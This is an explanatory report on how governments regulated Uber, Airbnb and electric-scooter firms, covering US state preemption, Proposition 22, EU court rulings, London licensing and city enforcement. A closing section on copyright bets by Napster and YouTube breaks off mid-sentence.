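In the United States, Uber won new laws that let people without a commercial license carry paying passengers in their own cars. Most Western European countries refused to allow this. Uber still operates widely in Europe under licenses, and London was one of five metropolitan areas that together produced about a quarter of its ride bookings in 2018. But UberPop, the European version of its cheap American service, had failed in the other rich democracies by the time *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) compared the company's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. The difference can be easy to miss in the app, because "UberX" means an ordinary motorist in an American city and a commercially licensed driver in a European one.

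### The American state laws

In October 2010, a few months after Uber launched as UberCab, San Francisco's transport agency ordered it to stop operating. The company connected passengers with licensed limousine drivers but had no taxi license. Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018) recounts that it dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating, arguing that the existing rules did not cover its business. In June 2012 two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, began letting people drive passengers in their own cars, and Uber copied them a month later with UberX.

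California legalized this arrangement in September 2013 without a vote in its legislature. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which already licensed limousines, created a category called the "transportation network company" for firms that use an app to connect passengers with drivers of private cars. These firms needed a state permit and had to check drivers' criminal records, have the cars inspected and carry $1 million of insurance for each trip. San Francisco's taxi regulator no longer had authority over them.

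Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014 and barred its cities and counties from adding rules. According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017), 45 legislatures had passed ride-hailing laws by May 2017, six of which dealt only with insurance, and 37 states had taken away some or all local power over the companies. That August, the institute counted 33 states with explicit preemption and seven with partial preemption, as cited by Mobility Lab. After Vermont passed its law in 2018, Oregon was the only state without one.

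A typical state law lets a company operate statewide under one permit and specifies that it is not a taxi company. In return, the company must run background checks on its drivers, usually without fingerprints, and make sure they have insurance. Neither personal nor commercial policies clearly covered paid trips in a private car, so in 2015 Texas set minimum coverage based on what the driver is doing. A driver who is logged on and waiting needs at least $100,000 of injury coverage per incident. From the moment the driver accepts a ride until the last passenger gets out, the minimum is $1 million. If the driver's own policy has lapsed, the company must pay.

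The companies lobbied for these laws because state rules were generally lighter than the city rules they replaced. They and their supporters also reasonably argued that local rules were inconvenient, since a driver who took passengers between San Antonio and Austin could need a permit from each city. But the institute doubted that local rules had slowed the companies' national growth much, and states often did not take up the powers that cities lost. Mobility Lab, which belongs to a county government in Virginia and so has a stake in local control, gives wheelchair access and trip data as examples. New York City required companies to provide timely rides in wheelchair-accessible cars, while most state laws only required the app to let passengers ask for one. Only six states had extensive agreements to share data.

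Some big cities kept their powers, because the laws of New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Nevada made exceptions for New York City, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Las Vegas. Alabama and Alaska let local governments ban the companies but not regulate or tax them. Oregon came close to passing a preemption bill, but in 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball in Portland and other cities to identify city regulators and show them cars that did not exist. Support for the bill then collapsed.

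The Regulatory Review's *Uber and Lyft Lobby Their Way to Deregulation and Preemption* (2018) reported that Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. The article summarized the National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), in which labor advocates called the speed of the companies' success in the states "unprecedented". The number of lobbyists indicates how hard the companies tried, but not how many of these laws would have passed anyway. Thelen cites a finding by Collier and colleagues that most of the bills received more than 70 percent support from both parties.

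### Austin

In December 2015, the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass a fingerprint check. Uber and Lyft collected enough signatures to force a referendum on replacing the council's rules with their own, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On May 7, 2016, 56 percent of voters sided with the council. Both companies stopped service in the city two days later.

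The dispute over fingerprints was partly about safety. A commercial background check searches court records only in particular places, so it can miss convictions elsewhere. A fingerprint check covers more records and makes it harder to use another person's name. Houston, which also required one, told legislators that it had caught several applicants with serious criminal records who had passed a commercial check. Opponents replied that fingerprint records can include an arrest but not how the case ended. Because police in many cities arrest Black and Hispanic people at higher rates, the check could unfairly exclude some of them. *Texas may consider how transportation network companies are regulated* (2017), a House Research Organization briefing for Texas legislators, sets out both arguments.

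Uber and Lyft also objected to the cost and delay of fingerprinting for drivers, many of whom wanted only part-time work. But the rule did not make the business impossible, since ride-hailing companies were operating under Houston's fingerprint rule at the time, and smaller ones took over the Austin market after Uber and Lyft left. By leaving, the two large companies avoided setting a precedent for other cities and gave state legislators a reason to act.

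A Texas bill for statewide rules failed in committee in 2015. By February 2017 legislators had filed four more, all of which would have removed most or all local control. They passed one, HB 100, and the governor signed it on May 29. It required background checks but not fingerprints, and it overrode the rules of about 20 cities. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the day he signed it.

Supporters of the state law argued that Texas cities have only the powers the state gives them, so the state may take back a power that a city uses badly. Opponents replied that Austin's voters had just chosen their own safety rule. The companies had lost the local referendum despite having many customers and spending millions of dollars on advertising, but they got what they wanted from state legislators, most of whom did not represent Austin.

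### Proposition 22

Some state laws also strengthened the companies' claim that their drivers were independent contractors, who, unlike employees, have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance. Delaware's 2016 statute presumes that a driver is a contractor if certain conditions are met, and it bars cities from setting drivers' pay. Florida's 2017 statute declares that a ride-hailing company does not control its drivers or their cars, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, a table of state laws.

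California moved in the opposite direction. A 2018 ruling by its Supreme Court and a 2019 statute, AB 5, made a worker an employee unless the company could show, among other things, that the work fell outside its usual business. A ride-hailing company would struggle to show this about its drivers. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both threatened to shut down in the state, but an appeals court suspended the order, so they were still operating when Californians voted that November on a measure the companies had written.

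The measure, Proposition 22, made drivers contractors as long as the company did not set their hours or require them to accept particular rides. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, then a record for a California ballot measure and roughly ten times what their opponents spent. Nearly 59 percent of voters approved it.

Drivers got some benefits in exchange, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the local minimum wage and, for those who drove enough hours, payments toward health insurance. The guarantee covers only the time between accepting a request and dropping off the passenger. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged on for ten hours, six of them on trips. The guarantee comes to $108, plus 30 cents per mile on those trips, and the driver has to pay for the car. An employee paid the minimum wage for all ten hours would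 earn $150.

A trade union and several drivers challenged the measure in court. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The court decided only whether voters could remove drivers from the state's workers' compensation system, since the constitution gives the legislature full power over that system. It held that they could, because voters share this power.

In October 2025 California's governor signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Federal antitrust law had made this difficult, because contractors who negotiate their pay together may be fixing prices. Thelen describes how Seattle's city council voted 9–0 in 2015 to let drivers unionize, but a business group sued and tied the measure up in court. California's law puts the bargaining under state supervision to protect it from antitrust claims. Uber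 and Lyft dropped their opposition to the law in a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry against accidents caused by uninsured drivers.

### The European court rulings

Uber also tried to overcome local rules in Europe by appealing to a higher level of government. In 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber for unfair competition over UberPop. The Spanish judge asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Uber was providing a transport service or an "information society service", which is roughly a paid service provided remotely and electronically at the customer's request.

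National governments' power over Uber depended on whether EU law treated it as an information society service or a transport company. An EU directive on electronic commerce forbids member states to require prior authorization simply for providing an information society service. It also limits their power to restrict a service based in another member state, and Uber ran its European business from the Netherlands. Transport has its own rules in the EU treaties, and the EU had not adopted common rules for rides in private cars within cities, so each country could decide how to regulate Uber if it was a transport company.

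On December 20, 2017, the Court ruled that Uber was providing a transport service. It accepted that connecting drivers with passengers could be an information society service on its own, but held that Uber's app was part of a larger service whose main element was the ride. Without the app, UberPop's amateur drivers would not have offered rides, and passengers would not have found them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over how drivers worked. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct fell below its standards.

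Member states could therefore require licenses for such a service or ban it, within the general limits of EU law. In April 2018 the Court ruled that France could make it a crime to run a service like UberPop, and that it did not have to notify the European Commission of the new law first, although it would have had to for a rule aimed at information society services.

Airbnb fared better in a case the Court decided on December 19, 2019. A French tourism-industry association complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without the license that a 1970 law required. The Court held that Airbnb was an information society service, because its website was separable from the accommodation. Hosts could find guests in other ways, as they had long before Airbnb existed, and they set their own rents. France had not notified the Commission and Ireland of the license requirement beforehand,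 so it could not enforce the requirement against Airbnb's Irish company. The ruling covered the platform and left governments free to regulate the hosts.

Uber had argued that it only connected independent drivers with customers, but it also controlled fares and drivers, and it would have struggled to offer a quick, standardized ride otherwise. A company that gave up that control would have had a better case. In 2020, for example, the Court classified a Romanian app that only put passengers in touch with licensed taxis as an information society service.

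Uber had already withdrawn UberPop from Spain, Germany and Sweden before the *Elite Taxi* ruling, so the ruling cannot explain why the service failed. But a ruling in Uber's favour could have helped the company across the EU, roughly as state legislatures had in the United States.

### Licensing in London

London already had a license that suited Uber. Britain distinguishes taxis, which can pick up passengers in the street, from private hire cars, which passengers must book in advance. Uber got a private hire operator's license in 2012 and worked with licensed drivers. Its later disputes with Transport for London, the city's transport authority, were about whether it was fit to keep the license.

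In September 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's London license. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, how drivers obtained their medical certificates and criminal-record checks, and how the company had explained its use of Greyball in London. A petition supporting Uber gained 500,000 signatures within hours, Thelen reports, but TfL did not back down. The law let Uber keep operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate granted it a 15-month license. By then Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified and told the court how it had changed.

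TfL refused a longer renewal in November 2019. A fault in Uber's systems had let people upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers under those drivers' names. At least 14,000 trips were affected, and some of the drivers had no license. In September 2020 a second judge found Uber fit to operate despite its "historical failings" and granted it an 18-month license. TfL itself gave the company a 30-month license in March 2022, and Uber has continued to operate in London since.

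Uber's many users may have made politicians less willing to ban it permanently, but the judges based their decisions on whether the company had fixed its problems. TfL could raise those problems because Uber's license kept expiring. TfL never removed Uber from the streets, but its two refusals to renew the license forced the company to defend its safety record in court.

### Drivers' status in Britain and the EU

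In February 2021, a few months after California's voters decided the status of Uber's drivers there, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the drivers who had sued Uber were "workers", a British category between employee and contractor. This gave them a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The judges looked at how the work was done and gave little weight to Uber's written contracts. Uber set the fares and terms, penalized drivers who turned down too many requests, and limited their contact with passengers.

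The court also held that the drivers were working whenever they were logged on, in the area where they were licensed, and willing to accept trips. That is more generous than Proposition 22, which leaves out waiting time. Uber responded by offering holiday pay, pensions and a minimum wage to its more than 70,000 British drivers, but it counted their hours only from the moment they accepted a trip.

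The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, takes a similar approach. Member states must put it into national law by December 2, 2026. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires human oversight of decisions that software makes about workers and bans automated dismissals, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* notes. Each country will apply its own definition of employment, so the same Uber driver could be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another.

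### Explaining the difference

*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) describes four basic ways governments can respond when a new kind of business does not fit old rules: block it, exempt it, apply the existing rules, or write new ones. Most American states wrote new rules for Uber and left taxis under the old ones. Germany applied its existing rules, which in effect blocked UberPop. Sweden kept its licensing and tax requirements but planned to change its taxi meter rules so that Uber's licensed service could comply.

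Thelen used newspaper coverage to see who was involved in these disputes. She collected 631 articles about Uber and its regulation, published between the company's launch in each country and June 2016, and recorded which groups each article mentioned.

| Share of articles that mention | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi industry | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| City governments | 28% | 11% | Not in top five |
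| National government | Not in top five | 11% | 36% |
| Tax authorities | Not in top five | Not in top five | 28% |
| Unions | 15% | 4% | 8% |

Newspaper coverage measures attention more than influence, and the Swedish figures rest on only 89 articles. But Uber's difficulties in Europe are hard to explain by the strength of trade unions, since the table shows that unions appeared more often in American articles than in German or Swedish ones. In Germany the courts stopped UberPop before its drivers' employment status became a major issue. In Sweden that status mattered less because most social benefits do not depend on having an employer. Stronger unions do help to explain what happened later, when European governments and courts dealt with working conditions.

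Nor do loose taxi rules alone explain where Uber succeeded. German and American cities both limited the number of taxis before Uber arrived, yet the company's results in the two countries were nearly opposite. Sweden had removed its limits in 1990, so Uber entered easily as a taxi operator, but UberPop did not last there either. An existing private hire license mattered more than how strict the rules were overall, because it gave Uber a legal way to operate. That helps explain why the company did well in London, but not why American governments allowed unlicensed drivers.

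Preemption explains part of Uber's success in American states. It was decisive in Austin, where the companies had lost both the council vote and the referendum. But *Uber Über Regulation?* found that regulators in 31 of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing. So most big cities were willing to have Uber in some form, and state laws mainly changed the terms. The possibility of state action may also have made cities more accommodating, and that effect is hard to separate from their own preferences.

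Uber had fewer favorable places to start in Germany, where a federal statute governs passenger transport and national associations represent taxi companies. It therefore could not play one city against another as it did in America. The associations also went to court quickly. Uber launched UberPop in Berlin in April 2014, and a Hamburg court issued an order against the service within days of its launch there that July. Taxi Deutschland, a taxi-booking service, then sued for a nationwide ban, which a Frankfurt court confirmed in March 2015. Legal uncertainty and heavy fines kept drivers away, and passengers faced long waits even in Munich, so the service never became good enough to attract a large following.

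The length of the legal wait cannot fully explain why Uber did better in American states. The March 2015 ruling in Germany came eleven months after the launch in Berlin, long enough for a firm that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every three months to reach about 13,000. California took only slightly longer, about 14 months from the launch of UberX, to create its new legal category. In California the service kept growing while officials wrote rules to legalize it, whereas German judges only had to decide whether it broke existing rules.

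German law also lets a business sue a competitor that gains an unfair advantage by breaking market rules, so the taxi industry could take Uber to court without waiting for a regulator to act. American taxi owners had less success in court. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Chicago taxi owners that the city had taken their property by allowing ride-hailing companies to compete under lighter rules.

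American courts did matter in disputes over drivers' employment status, but delay helped Uber, which kept growing while the disputes dragged on for years. Drivers had little power of their own, so lawyers usually spoke for them, which Collier and colleagues call "surrogate representation". They use the same term for how Uber spoke for customers and drivers in city and state politics, where its interests were closer to theirs. In their view, the result was "challenger capture", in which the new firm gets the regulation it wants, whereas the older idea of capture involved established firms.

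Public debate about Uber also differed between countries. American newspapers often presented Uber as an innovator that offered more choice and challenged an unpopular taxi monopoly, and politicians in both parties did not want to seem hostile to technology. German coverage more often portrayed it as a rich foreign company that ignored the law and threatened a well-run transport system. In Sweden, as in Denmark, the main issue was tax. Uber's payments went through the Netherlands, so the Swedish authorities had no record of what drivers earned, and drivers could set their taximeters to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. After undercover checks and a series of convictions, taxi companies and unions could both appeal to voters as taxpayers.

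It is hard to tell how much of this was cause and how much was effect. Germans may have been less sympathetic to Uber because few had ever been able to use it. Thelen gave timing a large role in a 2019 lecture, according to STIAS, the South African research institute that hosted it. She advised governments to act before Uber had a loyal following, or else to mobilize consumers themselves. This fits Germany, where the courts acted early. It fits London less well, because TfL twice refused Uber a license when it was already popular. But TfL was asking Uber to meet the conditions of its license, which did not require Londoners to give up the service for good.

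Uber has also expanded in Germany since Thelen wrote in 2018, when it offered only limited services in Berlin and Munich. It now operates in many German cities by working with licensed car-hire firms. Their cars must normally return to base after a trip unless they have another booking. This rule protects taxis, and Germany kept it when it reformed its transport law in 2021. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new law required taxi meters and seat sensors, and returned in 2025 by working with licensed taxi operators.

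## How did cities regain control over Airbnb and electric scooters?

Cities regained control over Airbnb mainly by making the company liable for the bookings on which it earned a fee, and over scooters by seizing them and then issuing a limited number of permits. Airbnb took much longer to bring under control. San Francisco, its home city, had banned most short rentals decades before the company started in 2008, but the city had no way to find thousands of rentals inside private homes.

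### San Francisco, 2014 to 2016

From 1981 to 2014, San Francisco effectively banned rentals to tourists in residential buildings to preserve affordable housing, as Judge James Donato (2016) recounts in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City & County of San Francisco*. The rentals kept spreading anyway, and the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors (2014), gave this as one reason for creating a "pathway to legalize this activity" in the ordinance that lifted the ban.

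The board passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 in October 2014, and it took effect the following February. It let permanent residents who registered with the city rent out their homes for up to 90 days a year while they were away, and without limit while they were there. The San Francisco Bay Guardian's *SF supervisors vote to legalize and regulate Airbnb's short-term rentals* (2014) reported that several stricter amendments failed by 5 votes to 6, including one that would have delayed legalization until Airbnb paid about $25 million in back hotel taxes.

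Opponents then took the issue to the voters. Proposition F, on the ballot in November 2015, would have limited short rentals to 75 days a year, whether or not the host was present. It would also have let people living within 100 feet of a rental sue over violations, and made it a crime for a platform to list a home unlawfully. A hotel workers' union provided much of the money for the measure, and tenant groups and some landlords supported it.

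Airbnb spent about $8.4 million to defeat Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals, according to Kokalitcheva (2015), in *San Francisco Voters Reject 'Anti-Airbnb' Ballot Measure*. The company claimed that its supporters had knocked on 285,000 doors. Voters rejected the measure by about 11 points, 55.6 percent to 44.4 percent. The final accounts in Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F* show that supporters of the measure raised $1.1 million and opponents raised $9.0 million, or about $81 for each vote against it.

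Airbnb's hosts, unlike most of its guests, could vote in San Francisco. Nicole Derse, the campaign's lead consultant, said in Campaigns & Elections' *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory* that her team contacted the company's 130,000 users in the city directly, and that 81 percent of the hosts it contacted voted, compared with about 45 percent of voters citywide. The campaign put little about Airbnb in its advertisements, which showed a neighbor spying through binoculars. It also told stories of middle-class hosts who needed the income from a spare room. An early poll had shown a near tie, so the campaign probably changed some minds, although consultants have an interest in taking credit for a victory.

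After the vote, many hosts still did not obey the existing law. By March 2016, only 1,647 of the 7,046 hosts Airbnb listed in the city had registered. That April, Fortune (2016) reported that the city's budget analyst had found 1,055 homes, 26 percent of all entire-home listings, rented out beyond the 90-day limit, for an average of 200 nights a year. The analyst blamed a lack of information, because the rentals had no signs outside and platforms did not disclose addresses or bookings.

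In June 2016, seven months after San Francisco voters rejected a ballot measure that Airbnb opposed, the city's supervisors passed a rule much like one of the measure's provisions. The rule made platforms liable for publishing listings of unregistered homes, and Airbnb sued. The company could not easily campaign against registration itself, because it agreed in court that hosts had to register.

### Why Section 230 did not protect bookings

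Airbnb's main defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state and local laws. Hosts write Airbnb's listings, so a court might strike down a rule that punished the company for publishing them. San Francisco asked the court to wait and rewrote its rule in August to remove any mention of listings. The new version made collecting a fee for booking an unregistered home a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in jail.

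Airbnb and HomeAway, a rival that had joined the case, argued that the change was cosmetic. To avoid illegal bookings, they would have to check each listing against the city's register and, in practice, remove those that failed. They argued that the city was therefore still making them act as publishers, only indirectly.

In November 2016 Donato refused to block the rule. He held that it regulated the companies' own conduct, since they could publish any listing as long as they did not take a booking fee for an unregistered home. They could also charge hosts for listing, as a newspaper charges for a classified advertisement. Airbnb had said only that it would "very likely" have to screen listings, which did not show that the rule required it to.

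Since 2015, Santa Monica, a city near Los Angeles, had allowed residents to rent out rooms while they stayed at home but banned almost all other rentals of 30 days or less. After San Francisco's change, Santa Monica also rewrote its law to regulate bookings. Airbnb and HomeAway challenged the new law in court, and in March 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the city.

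In *HomeAway.com, Inc. v. City of Santa Monica*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2019) ruled that Section 230 did not block the city from requiring platforms to compare incoming booking requests with its register. Those requests were not public, so checking them was different from reviewing what hosts had posted. She accepted that the companies would probably remove illegal listings, but considered this a business decision. She reasoned that if Section 230 covered every rule that gave a website a reason to remove something, internet companies would escape most local regulation. The court also rejected a free-speech claim, because a booking is a transaction.

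The legal scholar Eric Goldman (2016) objected in *Section 230 Ruling Against Airbnb Puts All Online Marketplaces At Risk* that San Francisco had "deputized" Airbnb to enforce its law. Courts had struck down similar duties to verify users in cases about classified advertising. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also filed a brief supporting the platforms in the Santa Monica case. Their objection has some force, because rules on bookings and rules on listings have very similar practical results. But the courts' distinction between them does matter for a site that only publishes advertisements and takes no share of the rent, because a rule on bookings doesn't apply to it. Such a rule did apply to Airbnb because it handled reservations and payments, which had helped strangers trust each other and given the company its income.

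### The settlement and the fall in listings

Airbnb and HomeAway settled with San Francisco in May 2017, on terms listed in the San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017). New hosts had to enter a registration number, or show that they had applied for one, before they could post a listing. Existing hosts had up to 240 days to register. The companies would send the city their listings every month and cancel future stays when the city told them a registration was invalid. They had thus agreed to screen listings, which the city had given up trying to require by law.

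The threat of fines works better on a platform than on individual hosts, whom inspectors have to investigate one at a time. Suppose a platform earns $80 from a booking and faces a $1,000 fine if the booking is illegal. It loses money on illegal bookings once the city detects more than 8 percent of them, and a monthly list makes detection far more likely.

Airbnb's San Francisco listings fell from 8,740 in late August 2017 to 4,191 in January 2018, according to Revenue Hub's *San Francisco A leaner vacation rentals market*, which reprints part of a San Francisco Chronicle report. Some of the lost listings were already out of use. Airbnb told the newspaper that about 4,000 listings had been inactive for six months.

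*Is Sharing Really Caring?*, a working paper by Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2021), gives better evidence because it also measures bookings. It compares neighborhoods in San Francisco and Chicago, where Airbnb had agreed to similar enforcement, with neighborhoods elsewhere in the same metropolitan areas. Enforcement cut nights booked per listing by 37 percent, so it removed many rentals that people were using.

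They also found that home prices fell by about 10 percent in the 25 percent of neighborhoods with the most Airbnb listings per resident, with little or no effect elsewhere. Foreclosures there more than doubled from a very low base, rising from 0.06 to 0.13 a month, or about one extra foreclosure per neighborhood every 14 months. Some owners had apparently relied on rental income to pay their mortgages. These findings support both Airbnb's claim that some hosts needed the money and the city's claim that short-term rentals made housing more expensive.

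### New York

New York State amended its housing law in 2010 to forbid renting out an apartment for less than 30 days in a building with three or more units, unless a permanent resident was present. City inspectors had to prove each violation, and the number of illegal listings kept growing. In 2014 the state's attorney general found that 72 percent of the units he reviewed in Airbnb's records appeared to break the law. A 2016 state law added fines of up to $7,500 for advertising an illegal rental. Airbnb sued, and settled once the city agreed to fine only hosts.

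In 2018 New York's city council ordered Airbnb and similar platforms to hand over details of their listings every month, including hosts' names and addresses. A federal judge blocked the rule in January 2019, a month before it was to take effect. He found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, because the city was demanding records on nearly every host without any specific suspicion. The city later agreed to a narrower version.

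Local Law 18, which the city adopted in January 2022, avoided much of this problem by requiring hosts to provide the information themselves. Anyone renting out a home for less than 30 days must register, live there permanently, be present during the stay and take no more than two guests. Platforms must check the registration before they process a payment. If they don't, the city can fine them up to $1,500 per booking or three times their fees, whichever is more. Airbnb sued again and called the law a de facto ban, but a state judge dismissed the case in August 2023.

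Enforcement began on September 5, 2023. Inside Airbnb, a project that collects data from the company's website, counted about 22,000 short-term listings that August and just over 3,000 in early October. The drop overstates how many homes returned to ordinary tenants, because many hosts stayed on the site but switched to a minimum stay of 30 days, which the law does not cover.

Three years later, more than 3,500 hosts were registered, Karp (2026) reported in the housing publication Brick Underground. New York's Office of Special Enforcement also lists more than 21,000 buildings where it will not register anyone, because the apartments are rent-regulated or public housing or because the building's rules forbid short rentals. In 2025 it filed its first lawsuit under the new penalties, concerning ten Manhattan apartments. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown*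 compares earlier listings with current registered hosts, which are different things, but 85% is close to the fall in listings in 2023.

The effect on rents is much harder to see. Bibler and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Sophie Calder-Wang that Airbnb cost New York's renters $178 million a year through higher rents. That is about $80 a year for each of roughly 2.2 million renting households. They also cite a study of American cities by Barron and others, in which a 1 percent increase in Airbnb listings raised rents by 0.018 percent. If this relationship held for a change as large as an 85 percent cut in listings, rents would fall by about 3 percent. Ordinary rent increases could hide a drop of that size within a year or two.

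Airbnb argued in 2024 that New York's law had failed, because rents were still rising and hotel prices had gone up faster in the city than in the rest of the country. The law could plausibly have raised hotel prices, since visitors had fewer alternatives. But the city was also using thousands of hotel rooms to shelter migrants, and since 2021 it had required a special permit for new hotels. Simply comparing prices before and after September 2023 cannot separate these causes. A convincing study would need comparable areas that the law did not affect.

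Airbnb's efforts to loosen the law have so far failed. A council bill introduced in 2024 would have let owners of one- and two-family homes rent them out while away and accept more guests. Supporters said it would help homeowners in Brooklyn and Queens, an argument similar to the one Airbnb had made about its San Francisco hosts in 2015. Airbnb also put $5 million into a political committee for the 2025 city elections. The bill had not passed when the council's term ended that December, and the registration system was still in force in September 2026.

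The European Union has adopted a similar approach to data. Since May 20, 2026, an EU regulation has required platforms to display hosts' registration numbers, make random checks and send national authorities regular data on each rental, usually monthly. The regulation does not limit how many nights a home can be rented or oblige any city to require registration. It mainly helps authorities find out which homes people are renting out, which is useful because the *Airbnb Ireland* ruling had made it harder to license the platform itself.

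### Scooters

Electric scooters posed a different problem because anyone could see them. Bird, founded by former Lyft and Uber executive Travis VanderZanden, put its first rental scooters on Santa Monica's streets in September 2017. Riders unlocked them with a phone and could leave them almost anywhere. The city said Bird lacked the proper licenses and filed a criminal complaint in December. Bird settled in February 2018, agreeing to pay more than $300,000 and obtain the licenses. It had kept operating throughout, so the fine was a modest cost of entering the market for a company that was raising money quickly.

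In late March 2018 Bird and two rivals, Lime and Spin, put electric scooters on San Francisco's streets without permits. Residents complained about people riding on sidewalks and leaving scooters in front of doorways and wheelchair ramps. By mid-April the city attorney had sent cease-and-desist letters, public works crews were impounding scooters, and the Board of Supervisors had voted to require permits. The companies had to remove their scooters by June 4 and apply for permits.

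The scooter companies had operated in the city for about ten weeks, less time than a firm that doubles every three months needs to double once. Riders had barely had time to form habits, and few people depended on scooters for income except those the companies paid to collect and charge them.

Twelve companies applied for permits. In August the city's transport agency chose Scoot and Skip, neither of which had taken part in the unpermitted launch, and initially allowed each 625 scooters. It rejected Bird, Lime, Spin, Uber and Lyft. The agency said it had compared the applicants' plans for safety, parking and service to poorer neighborhoods. Lime asked a court to stop the program, but a judge refused, and Scoot and Skip started in October.

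Santa Monica held its own contest that summer to choose scooter companies. When a selection panel recommended Uber and Lyft over Bird and Lime, Bird and Lime switched off their service for a day and urged riders to protest. The city then let all four operate but capped each company's fleet. Bird had its headquarters in Santa Monica and had been operating there for almost a year, far longer than in San Francisco.

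San Francisco did not keep the first movers out for long. In June 2019 Bird bought Scoot, which had a permit. That autumn the city gave new permits to Scoot, Lime, Spin and Uber's scooter business, and dropped Skip.

Permits did not make the business profitable. Investors valued Bird at more than $2 billion when it listed on the stock market in 2021, but Bird, which had also bought Spin, filed for bankruptcy in December 2023, and a new owner took over its operations in 2024. City regulation was only one cause of Bird's failure. Fleet caps and permit fees limited what the companies could earn, but scooters also wore out quickly, and the pandemic emptied the streets in 2020. Lime took over Uber's scooters that year and remains one of the largest operators.

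### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Fact on the ground it reversed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and data | Rentals that officials could not find | Most hosts ignore it unless the platform checks |
| Liability for each booking | Unregistered hosts' bookings and income | Hosts can switch to longer stays or to sites that take no booking fee |
| Impoundment | Scooters already on the street | It works only on property the city can find and remove |
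| Capped permits | The first movers' lead in fleet size and customers | Officials may choose badly, and a losing firm can buy a winner |

Registering homes and making Airbnb liable for bookings worked much better together than separately. San Francisco had a register for more than two years while most hosts ignored it, and without a register, Airbnb could not have told which bookings were for legal homes. A city could impound scooters without Bird's cooperation, and because Bird owned them, it lost the use of each one the city took. Airbnb owned none of the homes on its site, and a city could not practically impound an apartment, but it could make Airbnb stop collecting payment for one.

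Capped permits gave officials the most control over the companies themselves. Companies had to reapply when a permit expired, as Uber did in London, and a cap let officials limit a service's size before it had many users. San Francisco probably could not have held a similar contest for home-rental permits in 2014, when thousands of its residents were already earning money through Airbnb.

These measures did not restore cities' earlier rules. San Francisco still allows thousands of rentals that were illegal before 2014. States can also take these powers away from cities through preemption. Arizona barred its cities from banning short-term rentals in 2016, then gave back some powers in 2022 after complaints from towns such as Sedona. Arizona cities can now require a permit and suspend it after repeated violations, but unlike San Francisco, they still cannot limit rentals to people's own homes.

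## What happens when a firm bets on unsettled copyright law?

When a firm bets on unsettled copyright law, the people whose work it uses usually sue. The firm survives if it can afford to settle or can keep operating until a court accepts its position. Uber and Airbnb mostly faced officials who could choose not to enforce a rule, whereas copyright owners can sue under federal law themselves, in every state.

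Growth also increases the damages a firm could owe. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask an American court for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A service that adds a million works may gain users who will defend it, but it will also owe far more if it loses.

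### Napster and YouTube

Napster let people search for songs on one another's computers and download them for free. YouTube let people post videos for anyone to watch. Both grew quickly with the help of material that users had no right to share.

| | Napster | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and main lawsuit | June 1999; record companies sued that December | 2005; Viacom sued in March 2007 |
| What it held | An index of file names, while the songs stayed on users' computers | The videos themselves |
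| What it knew | The record industry had told it of more than 12,000 infringing files | Staff surveys estimated that 75–80 percent of streams contained copyrighted material |
| Safe harbor | Doubtful, and left for a trial that never took place | Applied, in a ruling six years after the lawsuit began |
| Binding injunction | March 2001, 21 months after launch | None |
| Owner | A startup that depended on loans from the media company Bertelsmann | Google, from November 2006 |
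| Offer to rights holders | $1 billion over five years, out of subscriptions it had not begun to sell | A share of advertising revenue and a tool for finding their clips |

YouTube bet that a safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 would cover a video site, though Congress had passed the law years before YouTube existed. A safe harbor is a rule that shields a firm from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. This one protects companies that store material for their users, so storing and playing the videos itself did not necessarily give YouTube the weaker case. Such a company doesn't have to look for infringement, but it must promptly remove a work when the owner sends a proper notice or when it learns of a specific infringement in some other way. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and it must not profit directly from infringement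 that it has the right and ability to control.

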